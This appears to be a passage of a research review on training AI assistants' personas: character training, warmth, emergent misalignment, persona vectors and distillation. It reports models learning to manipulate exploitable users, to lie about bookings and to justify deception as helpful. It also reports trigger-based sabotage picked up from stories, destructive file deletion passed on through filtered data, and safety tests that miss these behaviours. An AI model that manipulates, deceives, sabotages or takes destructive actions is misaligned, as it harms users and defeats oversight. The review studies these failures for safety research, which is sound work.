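At first, all the users rewarded such behaviour. Since that is unrealistic for therapy-style chats, Williams and colleagues split the users into two groups. An exploitable minority, whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded the model for encouraging their urges. The rest, whose descriptions implied independence, rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and treated the others appropriately. In one published comparison, two messages that differed only in the user's traits got opposite advice. The effect didn't depend on telling the model outright that a user was gullible.

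For a companion, this would make its persona inconsistent between users. Hanne could be blunt with a confident user and indulgent with a dependent one, yet stay consistent within each conversation. Tests that score one conversation at a time, or always use the same simulated partner, could miss the inconsistency. A better test would send Hanne the same request from users who differ only in how dependent they seem.

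Information about the user can also influence how readily a model disagrees, even without training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. These tests did not replicate the training experiment.

### Safeguards that failed

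Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training. Even when it made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-style chats. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so those scores overstated how much safer the model had become.

They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a simple harmful-or-not question, a written set of principles, a five-point scale, and using the rejected replies as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version consistently worked best. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. GPT-4o-mini can remove only the conversations it recognises as harmful, and discouraging a trip can look like ordinary advice.

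Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the tests showed no difference from the original model, presumably because they contained few of the cues that triggered the behaviour. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. It quite often showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive users, supposedly for their benefit, but rarely gave an openly harmful motive.

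### What simulated users cannot establish

These experiments show what training can do when feedback rewards harmful replies. They don't measure how often real people give such feedback, because the researchers instructed the simulated users to give it. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters even if only a small minority of people react this way. That is a convincing reason for concern, but the researchers chose the 2% figure for the experiment, so it isn't an estimate of how many users of a companion app are vulnerable.

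The simulated groups were probably also easier to tell apart than real ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the users' traits to imply either gullibility or independence, while a real user may be confident one day and desperate another. In most of the tasks, the assistant started as the same Llama model that simulated the feedback, so it may have learned what a Llama model rates highly.

Simulated users can't reveal lasting harm either, since nothing happens to them after the conversation. The therapy-style chats were only one reply long, and training on conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to produce significantly more harm. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF taught models to mislead the human participants judging their answers. The study supports the general mechanism, but it used factual and coding questions, where people have much less at stake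 than with a companion they have talked to for months.

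## Experiments that train the assistant's own character

Developers can also train the default persona, a process called character training, to make the assistant wittier, gentler or more candid with every user. Leading AI companies use it but don't disclose full details, and until late 2025 outside researchers had no open version to test.

### Open Character Training

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a complete training method with code, data and models. They started from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, which already behaved as ordinary assistants, and gave each model 11 personas, one at a time. Seven personas mostly concern manner: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, mathematical and poetic. One is sycophantic, and the other three concern values. The "flourishing" assistant tells hard truths for the good of humanity,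 the "loving" one is gentle and validates feelings, and the "misaligned" one hides bad advice behind a helpful tone.

Training has three stages:

1. The researchers write a constitution, a list of about ten statements in the first person. The humorous one includes being willing to tease the user gently.
2. A stronger model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution in its system prompt and answers a set of questions in character. The student model answers the same questions without the constitution. DPO then trains the student to prefer the teacher's replies to its own.
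3. The student writes about itself and talks to itself. Ten prompts, one of which asks for a Wikipedia-style biography, yield 1,000 texts each, and 2,000 more are ten-turn conversations in which the model plays both sides. SFT on these 12,000 transcripts finishes the training.

Ten statements leave most of a character undefined, so the researchers used an unusual third stage to have the model fill in the rest and then learn from what it had written. For example, the nonchalant Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight principles it lived by. Two copies of a sarcastic model had a detailed conversation about watching paint dry.

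Maiya and colleagues measured what had changed by having models choose between traits rather than answer questionnaires. They told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which, and had a judge guess the choice from the reply. They used 25,000 such choices to rank about 150 traits by how often the model preferred them. Before training, the three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44. After training on the loving constitution, it was 0.87, so the models' preferences had become much more alike. The models also became less likely to choose traits that clash with the constitution but that it never mentions.

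Lambert (2025), who advised the project, writes in *Opening the black box of character training* that imprinting a character is easy, but writing data that produces the character the developer intended is hard. He also found Qwen's existing personality harder to edit out than Llama's or Gemma's. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports the same difference between Gemma and Qwen at several sizes. In those experiments, the amount of training mattered more than most details of the constitution.

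### Telling the assistant to stop acting

A system prompt can also make a model sarcastic, and it takes almost no effort to write. Steering the model's activations can have the same effect. To compare both methods with training, Maiya and colleagues appended instructions to drop any role-play and answer as the model's real self. They then used a small classifier to predict which of the 11 personas each reply came from.

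System prompts often failed this test, and the models went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering did well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. Full character training had the highest average score.

The result's meaning depends on how one reads the instruction. A model that is sarcastic because of its system prompt obeys by becoming a plain assistant again, whereas a model trained to be sarcastic can obey and stay sarcastic, because sarcasm is now its default. The test therefore shows that training replaced the default persona, as intended, but not that the model would keep an assigned role against a user's wishes.

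A second test challenged the character without mentioning it. The original model answered a question in its usual manner, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more." The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of the classifier's labels that were right with the share of each persona's replies that it found. A perfect score is 1.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
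|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's replies only (stages 1 and 2) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| All three stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The self-written transcripts helped a good deal here, perhaps because many of them are long conversations, while the second stage trains on single replies. A run with only the biographies or only the conversations would show whether this is the reason.

A judge also found the trained models more coherent than the prompted ones in 89% of comparisons for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma. Steered replies were sometimes grossly exaggerated, with whole paragraphs in capitals. The judge was GLM 4.5 Air, which had also been the students' teacher model, so it may have favored replies in its own style. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity and suggest using human raters.

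The paper concludes that character training leaves general ability intact except in the misaligned persona, but its results on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, only partly support this. Qwen's score fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing constitution and to 47.4% with the loving one, and both drops were several times the margin of error. Llama's score hardly changed with the loving constitution, and Gemma's improved.

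### Whether the model comes to believe its part

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for the effect of training inside the model. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to be people such as Darwin, who would have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. They scored such claims with a truth probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to separate true from false statements. A score of 0 matches the average false statement and 1 the average true one. The researchers also presented a claim as the model's own statement, told it that many experts disagree, and counted how often it stood by the claim. Finally, they checked whether it used the claim in its reasoning when answering another question.

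| Training | Shift in probe score | Stands by the claim | Reasons from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

SFT produced convincing historical figures, with 98% giving the right identity, but they abandoned their opinions at the first challenge. Character training made the model much more committed and shifted its internal representation slightly. The last row comes from fine-tuning on harmful advice and uses different claims, so it is only roughly comparable. The first two rows differ in the amount and kind of training data as well as the method. A probe may also be detecting how plausible a sentence sounds in context, and Sturgeon and colleagues say they use "belief" as shorthand.

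For a companion app, the behavioural columns matter more. A Hanne trained on a few hundred sample answers might sound right but still drop her opinion about engine oil as soon as a customer says the experts disagree.

### From chat to email

Maiya and colleagues ran all of their tests in chat, the format of the training data. In May 2026, a replication used their released models and classifier on a different kind of task. The model received a long system prompt describing its tools, worked through a job step by step, and finally sent an email. The replication then ran the classifier on the email.

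In chat, the replication closely matched the original, with F1 scores of 0.94 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma. In emails, the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.55, compared with about 0.09 for guessing. Models trained only on the teacher's replies scored 0.18 to 0.26, so the self-written transcripts still helped. Some personas carried over to emails much better than others.

A commenter reasonably objected that a model may just show less of its character in emails. Someone who asks a sarcastic assistant to write to a landlord probably doesn't want sarcasm in the letter, so leaving it out could be good judgment. In response, the replication's author did another run without tools, asking only for a draft of the email. Most of the drop came from the tool-using setup, and a smaller part came from the email itself.

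That answers much of the objection, but the classifier learned to recognise personas from chat replies, so it may miss a poetic assistant whose emails are poetic in a different way. People could check this by reading the emails. The models are also small, and a larger one might keep more of its character outside chat. Still, the size of the drop is a good reason not to assume that an assistant with a pleasant character in chat will have the same character in other tasks, such as booking a flight.

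### Traits instilled before post-training

A character that fades when the format changes might also fade when training continues. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested this with midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and post-training. OpenAI trained one copy of a model the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 fictional articles, plots and lectures in which AI systems choose to behave well. A second copy was trained on the same kind of text about AI systems that behave badly, and a third had no midtraining. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on maths, code and reasoning, with no safety training.

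| Test after post-training | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions like the fiction | The copy trained on good AI did best and the copy trained on bad AI worst, by a smaller margin than in earlier work |
| Chat, such as following OpenAI's Model Spec or resisting blackmail | The two midtrained copies did about equally well on most tests, and at least as well as the third |
| Tasks with tools, such as coding problems that can only be passed by cheating | No significant difference on average |

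On one chat benchmark, the copy trained on text about misbehaving AI scored as better aligned than the copy trained on text about good AI. OpenAI has no good explanation, but suggests that either kind of text may make AI ethics more prominent to the model. Scores on most of the chat tests rose during reinforcement learning, so this later stage seems to have mattered more than the earlier one.

The experiments cover one model and one kind of document, and OpenAI calls them preliminary. The effects of character training might not disappear in the same way, because fiction about other AI systems is a very indirect way to tell an assistant who it is. Even fiction can have a strong effect when it comes last in training, as it did in *Story Imprinting* (2026). The paper fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on stories about one person asking another for advice. When 100 of the stories (1.7%) depicted sabotage, the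 assistant sabotaged the user in 16% of conversations that contained the trigger, compared with less than 1% when all the stories were benign. The adviser in the stories was human, so the assistant seems to have picked up the trait because the role resembled its own. The obvious next experiment is to run full post-training after the stories.

### Training one trait and getting another

*Side Effects of Character Training*, a study on the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, examines what else changes when a developer trains one character. It used the 11 constitutions from Open Character Training to train Qwen 2.5 7B models, then scored each model on all 11. The scoring method, EigenBench, gives two models a moral dilemma and has a third judge which reply better fits a given constitution. The tested models serve as judges, along with Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5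 Pro. EigenBench gives more weight to judges that score well themselves and converts the results to Elo points, where a gain of 120 means that a model's share of the weighted scores has doubled.

Training usually worked, with models gaining an average of 156 points over the original on the constitution they were trained on. The exception was "goodness", the study's name for the flourishing constitution, where the gain was only 15 points, probably because Qwen's makers had already trained Qwen to be helpful and honest. Every other kind of training lowered the model's goodness score, including training it to be loving. That conflict isn't surprising, because the goodness constitution calls for hard truths while the loving one calls for gentleness.

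The sarcastic model scored 140 points above the original on the misalignment constitution, compared with only 115 for the model trained to be misaligned. *Side Effects of Character Training* treats this as a harmless-looking trait bringing a harmful one with it, but one of the published examples suggests that the judges may have taken sarcasm literally. Asked whether to hide its growing control over a city's traffic lights, the sarcastic model answers "Oh yes!" and then describes itself as an "autonomous traffic dictator". Read literally, that is agreement, but a person would probably take it as a refusal. One result counts against this explanation: when a model was sarcastic because of its system prompt, the judges recognised the irony as a performance. People should read the replies before anyone concludes that training a model to be sarcastic makes it misaligned.

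Prompting had different side effects from training. Training on the mathematical constitution raised the model's score by 223 points, while using it as a prompt lowered the score by 26. A prompt asking for misalignment even raised goodness, because the model resisted it and gave principled answers. When the researchers combined three trained characters with three prompts, training accounted for about 79% of the explained variation in scores and the prompt for 21%. Training's share was 95% on the loving constitution but only 43% on the misalignment constitution, where a loving prompt reversed most of the effect of misaligned training. That is reassuring, although it comes from nine combinations and one small model. It is also unclear which models the study tested, because its main text describes the adapters that Maiya and colleagues released, while an appendix lists different training settings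 and says that the 11-by-11 comparison used models from before the introspection stage.

### What warmth does to accuracy

Warmth is the trait most often wanted in companion apps. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026; preprint 2025) measured the drawbacks of training models to be warm. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer without changing the content. They then used SFT on the rewritten replies to produce warm versions of four open models and of GPT-4o. Finally, they tested the models on factual and medical questions and on resistance to conspiracy theories.

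The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The table shows how many percentage points higher the warm models' error rates were.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and an emotion | 8.9 |
| The question and sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| The question and deference to the model | 5.2 |
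| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down says that the Earth is flat. The original model kindly corrects the error, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points. These are well above the average for plain questions and presumably reflect the harder conditions.

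Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so the study needed controls. Ibrahim and colleagues ran several:

- Warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of knowledge and maths, except for Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- Warm replies were shorter (734 characters against 877). Adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
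- Three models learned from the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, and in 79% of conditions they made significantly fewer errors than the warm versions.
- A system prompt asking for warmth also reduced accuracy, but by less and less reliably.

The cold models are the most persuasive control because they rule out fine-tuning itself as the cause of the damage, but they don't quite isolate warmth. The researchers checked only 50 of the messages GPT-4o rewrote, and it may have softened some corrections. If so, a warm model could have learned vagueness from its examples. That would matter little to a developer, who would probably make the data the same way, but better examples could then fix the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples from people who disagree warmly and honestly,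 such as skilled therapists.

The cold result suggests that Hanne's blunt manner needn't make her less accurate. For a sympathetic companion, the risk of error is greatest with the users who most need a correct answer. Nobody yet knows how often such errors happen in practice, because the test added sad remarks to quiz questions, and people rarely ask trivia questions when they are upset.

### Emergent misalignment

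Warmth training changed a neighbouring trait. Emergent misalignment is a larger jump, in which narrow training leads to bad behaviour in unrelated conversations. The persona selection model explains this as a change of character. According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), Betley and colleagues first produced emergent misalignment by training models on insecure code, and Turner and colleagues then did so with bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. Soligo and colleagues found similar directions in the activations of separately trained models, and could use a direction from one model to suppress misalignment in another.

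The effect is usually partial. When Sturgeon and colleagues asked three such models open-ended questions, between 6% and 12.6% of the replies were coherent and misaligned, compared with none before training. The model answers as the usual assistant most of the time and occasionally as a worse character, which is a failure of persona consistency as well as of safety.

Later work has complicated the finding. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models and 13 datasets and found that models that misbehaved at similar overall rates could do so in quite different ways. Deception rose most consistently, and replies became less coherent in every model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) induced misalignment but found it sensitive to trivial features of the data. A handful of good examples seemed to remove it immediately, but the researchers then noticed that the good and bad examples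 differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour.

The most useful follow-up tries to predict how far a trait will spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe or sycophantic advice on one subject, then tested them on others. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the share of replies that show the trait on the trained subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ the share on a new one, then roughly

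$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function, which stretches percentages near 0 and 100 so that the points fall on a straight line. For a given pair of subjects, models from different families fell on nearly the same line. Changing the learning rate or length of training moved a model along that line but didn't change the slope $\beta$ much, so a developer could reduce the spread only by teaching the trait less well.

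Training only some of the layers did change the slope. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to do-it-yourself repairs, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. Suppose $\alpha$ is −0.5 in both cases. If 95% of the medical replies are unsafe, the first slope gives 70% unsafe replies about repairs and the second gives 54%. If only 20% of the medical replies are unsafe, the first gives 15% and the second 21%, so the flatter line reduces the spread only once the model has learned the trait well.

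Sycophancy, by contrast, appeared on new subjects about as often as on the trained one, whichever layers were trained. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that sycophantic and fabricating characters spread across subjects more strongly than an evil one. It looks hard to train an assistant to flatter people only about their legal problems, although the subjects in these tests were all requests for advice and so fairly similar.

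The prediction was also less accurate for some traits than others. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted a model's behaviour from the other four, the median $R^2$ (where 1 is perfect) was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice. Developers need to keep a wanted trait while losing an unwanted one, and training the last layers hasn't yet been shown to do this, because the wanted and unwanted traits were the same in these experiments.

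### Persona vectors

Testing a model on every subject is slow, and a developer would like a warning while training is still running. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are meant to provide one. The idea is that a trait such as sycophancy corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. Researchers can estimate a direction of this kind by averaging the activations when the model shows the trait, averaging them when it doesn't, and subtracting:

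$$v=\bar a_{\text{trait}}-\bar a_{\text{no trait}},\qquad s=\langle a,v\rangle$$

The projection $s$ measures how far the activations $a$ in a new reply point in that direction. If $s$ for sycophancy rises from one checkpoint to the next, the assistant is probably becoming more sycophantic. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) used this measure alongside an LLM judge's ratings and the choices that models made in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. This is a sensible precaution because $s$ measures activations rather than behaviour.

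It is less certain whether a vector stays valid while the model changes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found the vectors informative at many checkpoints and after post-training. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which used them to audit finished models, leaves open whether its map of traits would still hold after fine-tuning. Sturgeon and colleagues found that emergent misalignment rotated their truth direction by about 55 degrees (a cosine of about 0.58), so a developer who kept using the old direction could misread how the model had changed.

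The same vector can also limit a trait. Inference-time steering subtracts it while the finished model writes, whereas preventative steering adds it during fine-tuning. The activations then already point towards, say, sycophancy, so training puts less pressure on the weights to change in that direction. When the developer removes the vector afterwards, less of the trait should remain. *VSPO* (2026) instead builds steering into reinforcement learning to give the model more varied behaviour to learn from.

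Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked whether the preventative method changes anything else. They fine-tuned three models, with and without steering, on data that raised sycophancy or hallucination to between 89% and 100%. The table shows how much of each trait remained at the strongest steering setting, and how often harmful requests from the HarmBench test succeeded, first without steering and then with it.

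| Model | Sycophancy left | Harmful requests that succeeded | Hallucination left | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.8% | 20% → 14% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 76.4% | 48% → 48% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Steering against hallucination left most of the hallucination in place but made the models refuse more harmful requests. Much of that increase may have only reversed an effect of fine-tuning on the hallucination data, which had made the models far more compliant with such requests. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, the score on one safety test improved by 6 points while the score on another got worse by 17. Scores for general knowledge and coherence hardly moved throughout, so a developer who checked only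 those would have missed all of these changes.

Tang and colleagues ran each setting once and give no confidence intervals, so the rise from 8.2% to 11.9% on Llama could be noise. The fall from 91.2% to 6.3% is almost certainly too large to be explained that way.

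## Experiments on distillation

Distillation is meant to transfer a teacher model's skill to a student model. The student can also acquire parts of the teacher's persona, such as its name, manner or values, and it acquires some of these even when the training text never mentions them.

### Three ways to learn from a teacher

Developers use the word "distillation" for three procedures. In the table, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a reply, and $T$ and $S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to text.

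| Procedure | What the student learns from | What training reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the teacher's text | Replies that the teacher wrote | $-\log S(y\mid x)$ |
| Matching token probabilities | The teacher's probabilities for the next token | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T\,\Vert\,S)$ at each position |
| Scoring the student's text | Replies that the student wrote, with the teacher's probability for each | $\log S(y\mid x)-\log T(y\mid x)$ |

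Suppose a teacher playing Hanne, the blunt ferry mechanic, begins a reply about a pump with "Broken" 97% of the time and "Sadly" 3% of the time. A single written reply contains only one of these openings, while the teacher's token probabilities give the student both figures. If the student begins its own reply with "Certainly!", the teacher gives that opening a very low probability, and training makes it rarer. A developer who buys replies from another company usually gets only the text, without the probabilities.

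### Borrowed characters and names

Some developers distil characters on purpose. *Character-LLM* (2023) used GPT-3.5 to write scenes from the lives of historical figures, celebrities and fictional characters, then used the scenes to train models to play them. In interviews, these models did better than general instruction-following models of the time, such as Alpaca. *OpenCharacter* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used large numbers of synthetic personas to train role-playing models that users can customise. Maiya and colleagues used distillation to change the default assistant's manner, by training student models to prefer a teacher's in-character replies to their own.

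A student can also pick up its teacher's name by accident. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) classified the forms this takes: models claim to be another model, name the wrong creator, claim another model's abilities, or send users to its documentation. The problem persisted in 2026, when *Just Ask* reported that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI, and some named more than one.

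A model calling itself by another model's name is only weak evidence of distillation. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) used prompts designed to make models reveal another identity. In response, Alibaba's Qwen-Max-0919 would say it wouldn't role-play and then call itself Claude. The study interprets this as a sign that Qwen had absorbed Claude's safety training, but also notes that models can learn such statements from chatbot output on the web. Microsoft openly trained Phi-4 on GPT output, but Phi-4 didn't get the study's highest score for identity confusion.

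### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student can learn a trait from unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. In their main experiment, as Blank, Bhatia and colleagues describe it in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a teacher is told in its system prompt that it loves owls and then continues lists of numbers. A filter discards any output that refers to owls. A student trained on the remaining numbers then prefers owls too.

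The student may pick up a way of speaking along with the preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the example of a student that was trained on numbers from a cat-loving teacher and answered a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect in the original experiments required the teacher and student to start from the same model or from models that behave alike. The effect also seems to depend on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. When Blank and colleagues instead trained all the weights of three open models, the students showed no more of the trait than the original models.

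These conditions are common when a small developer adapts an open model. If the developer had the model write maths answers while playing Hanne, then used LoRA to train a fresh copy on those answers, some of Hanne's bluntness could in principle end up in the copy's default persona.

### A direction shared by teacher and student

Blank and colleagues explain subliminal learning with a steering vector, which works like a persona vector. They measured how far the owl prompt moves the teacher's activations $h$ on average, and how far training moves the student's:

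$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{original}}(\text{owl prompt},x)-h_{\text{original}}(\text{neutral prompt},x)\big]$$

$$v_{\text{student}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(\text{neutral prompt},x)-h_{\text{original}}(\text{neutral prompt},x)\big]$$

As training went on, the student's shift came to point in much the same direction as the teacher's. To test whether this direction caused the transfer, the researchers removed it from the teacher's activations but kept the owl prompt. The teacher's numbers then transmitted almost none of the trait. Adding the direction without the owl prompt was enough to transmit it. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of its new preference.

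Adding the owl direction makes the teacher talk about owls, but it also slightly changes which numbers the teacher chooses. The filter removes mentions of owls but leaves the changed numbers. Training a copy of the same model to predict those numbers pushes its activations a little in the owl direction at each step, so the copy also acquires the preference for owls. In another model, the direction for owls affects numbers differently, so training on the same data doesn't produce the preference. In the experiments, for example, the directions extracted from OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

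The theory also predicts which traits transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals and found that a student could generally learn from numbers to prefer the same animals that a vector could make the original model prefer. The vector had no effect for four animals, and none of those preferences transferred. They also steered the teacher towards different styles of speech. Pirate talk and Shakespearean English transferred to the student through numbers, but baby talk and Gen Z slang, which the vectors rarely produced even in the teacher, did not.

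This suggests that a simple trait like Hanne's bluntness could transfer this way, but probably not her brother's move to Ålesund. The explanation is incomplete, since part of the student's preference remained after the researchers undid the shift. Subliminal learning also depends on the optimizer. It occurred with optimizers such as Adam, which scale the step for each parameter separately, but not with plain gradient descent. Blank and colleagues mention other work that produced it with plain gradient descent, but they couldn't reproduce that result.

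### Values that travel with science answers

Developers rarely train students on random numbers, so it matters more whether a teacher's ordinary answers pass on its values to the student. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) tested this with students that started from a different model than their teachers.

The researchers began with 22 short scenarios in which an AI system has to decide between avoiding harm and reaching a goal. In one, a planned change carries a 2% chance of injury. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to hold back in such cases and another to go ahead. The two copies remained about equally good at science questions and about equally likely to refuse harmful requests.

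Both teachers and an unmodified copy then answered science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept about 6,900 questions that all three answered correctly, and used each teacher's answers to train a separate set of students. None of this text contained harmful requests or refusals. They tested the students on ManagerBench, in which a model running an operation chooses between its goal and people's safety. The table shows how often each student chose safety, with the teachers' scores in the last row.

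| Model | Before distillation | Unmodified teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35% | 46% | 31% | 59% |
| Ministral 8B | 14% | 25% | 19% | 34% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 24% | 45% | 28% | 52% |
| Teachers (Qwen3-32B) | – | 51% | 25% | 56% |

In one scenario, a delivery company can halve its delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Two Granite students, whose training differed only in which teacher had answered the science questions, listed nearly the same advantages and risks. The student of the harm-accepting teacher chose speed, pointing out that other companies already took such risks, while the student of the harm-avoiding teacher chose safety, saying it had a duty to minimise harm.

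According to the abstract, the harm-accepting teacher reduces harm avoidance, but this is true of all three students only in comparison with students of the unmodified teacher. Ministral and Granite avoided harm more often than before distillation, because even the harm-accepting teacher was at least as cautious as they had been. The students seem to have moved towards their teacher's level of caution. The unmodified teacher also made all three more cautious, so a developer could change an assistant's values through distillation without modifying the teacher.

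More caution isn't always an improvement. Qwen2.5 students of the harm-avoiding teacher were also less likely to pursue a goal when only property was at risk, doing so in 85% of cases, down from 94% before distillation.

The transfer was weaker with teachers based on Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. The gap between students of the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers was about 14 percentage points for Qwen2.5 students, 6 for Ministral students, and almost zero for Granite students. The two Mistral teachers differed from each other nearly as much as the two Qwen teachers did, so a weaker contrast between them probably does not fully explain the weaker transfer. Tang and Yen did not establish the cause.

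On two tests of refusing harmful requests, the students' results didn't differ consistently by teacher. But the teachers hardly differed on these tests either, so there was little difference to pass on. The result suggests that changing one value doesn't necessarily change refusals, but it leaves open whether distillation can transfer refusal habits.

### Which words carry the difference

Tang and Yen looked for the words that carried the teacher's values. They compared the two teachers at every position in an answer and marked a token as a divergence token if the teacher that wrote the answer would choose it there but the other teacher would not. Only about 2% of tokens qualified. Many were ordinary words or punctuation, such as "the", "how" or a full stop.

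They then trained new students, excluding those positions from training. As a control, they excluded the same number of random positions. The gap below is the difference in harm avoidance between students of the two teachers.

| Positions excluded from training | Gap for Qwen2.5 | Gap for Granite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 points | 23.5 points |
| Random positions | 27.1 points | 26.1 points |
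| Divergence tokens | 19.6 points | 9.5 points |

The effect is convincing for Granite but less certain for Qwen2.5. When Tang and Yen repeated the original training with different random seeds, Qwen2.5's gap ranged from 18.7 to 27.7 points, so a gap of 19.6 could be due to chance. Granite's gap ranged from 16.7 to 23.5, well above 9.5. A significant gap remained in both models, so the divergence tokens don't explain all of it.

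Paraphrasing the answers didn't remove the difference either. Before any distillation, Tang and Yen had each of the three student models rewrite the teachers' answers in its own words. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, students of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often. The rewriter could also influence the student. When Ministral, the least cautious of the three, rewrote the answers, Qwen2.5 became less cautious than it had been before distillation, whichever teacher the answers came from.

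A student can pick up a teacher's tendencies without training on the teacher's text. In another experiment, Qwen2.5 and Granite generated their own answers and a teacher only scored them. Harm avoidance in Qwen2.5 averaged 28.4% with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding one. For Granite, the averages were 33.4% and 42.5%. These gaps are smaller than those from training on the teacher's text, but the amount of training also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that scoring is safer.

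Steering vectors may not explain all of these results. The theory predicts that number sequences won't carry a trait between unrelated models, but Granite learned from Qwen's science answers. The two findings may be compatible, because words in prose have similar meanings across models, whereas a preference for certain numbers is meaningful only within the model that has it. Tang and Yen trained their students with LoRA, so it is unclear how much would transfer if a developer trained all the weights.

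### Filtering and later safety training

A student model can pick up an unwanted trait from its teacher even when the training data has been filtered. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher to delete files and accounts readily. They had it write plans for safe tasks and discarded every plan that contained words such as "delete", "remove" or "erase". A student trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

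The size of that effect is uncertain, since the rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs. A control student whose teacher had learned only reversible actions showed some of the same behaviour, so part of the increase may come from training on short plans of any kind. When the models could investigate before acting, only the part due to the teacher's habit remained.

Tang and Yen then tried to correct their students with DPO on 5,000 general safety preferences, which made both Qwen2.5 and Granite more cautious. The table compares students of the unmodified and harm-accepting teachers before and after this training.

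| Student | Unmodified teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 before DPO | 45.6% | 31.0% | 14.6 points |
| Qwen2.5 after DPO | 52.1% | 39.3% | 12.8 points |
| Granite before DPO | 44.7% | 28.1% | 16.6 points |
| Granite after DPO | 72.5% | 65.5% | 7.0 points |

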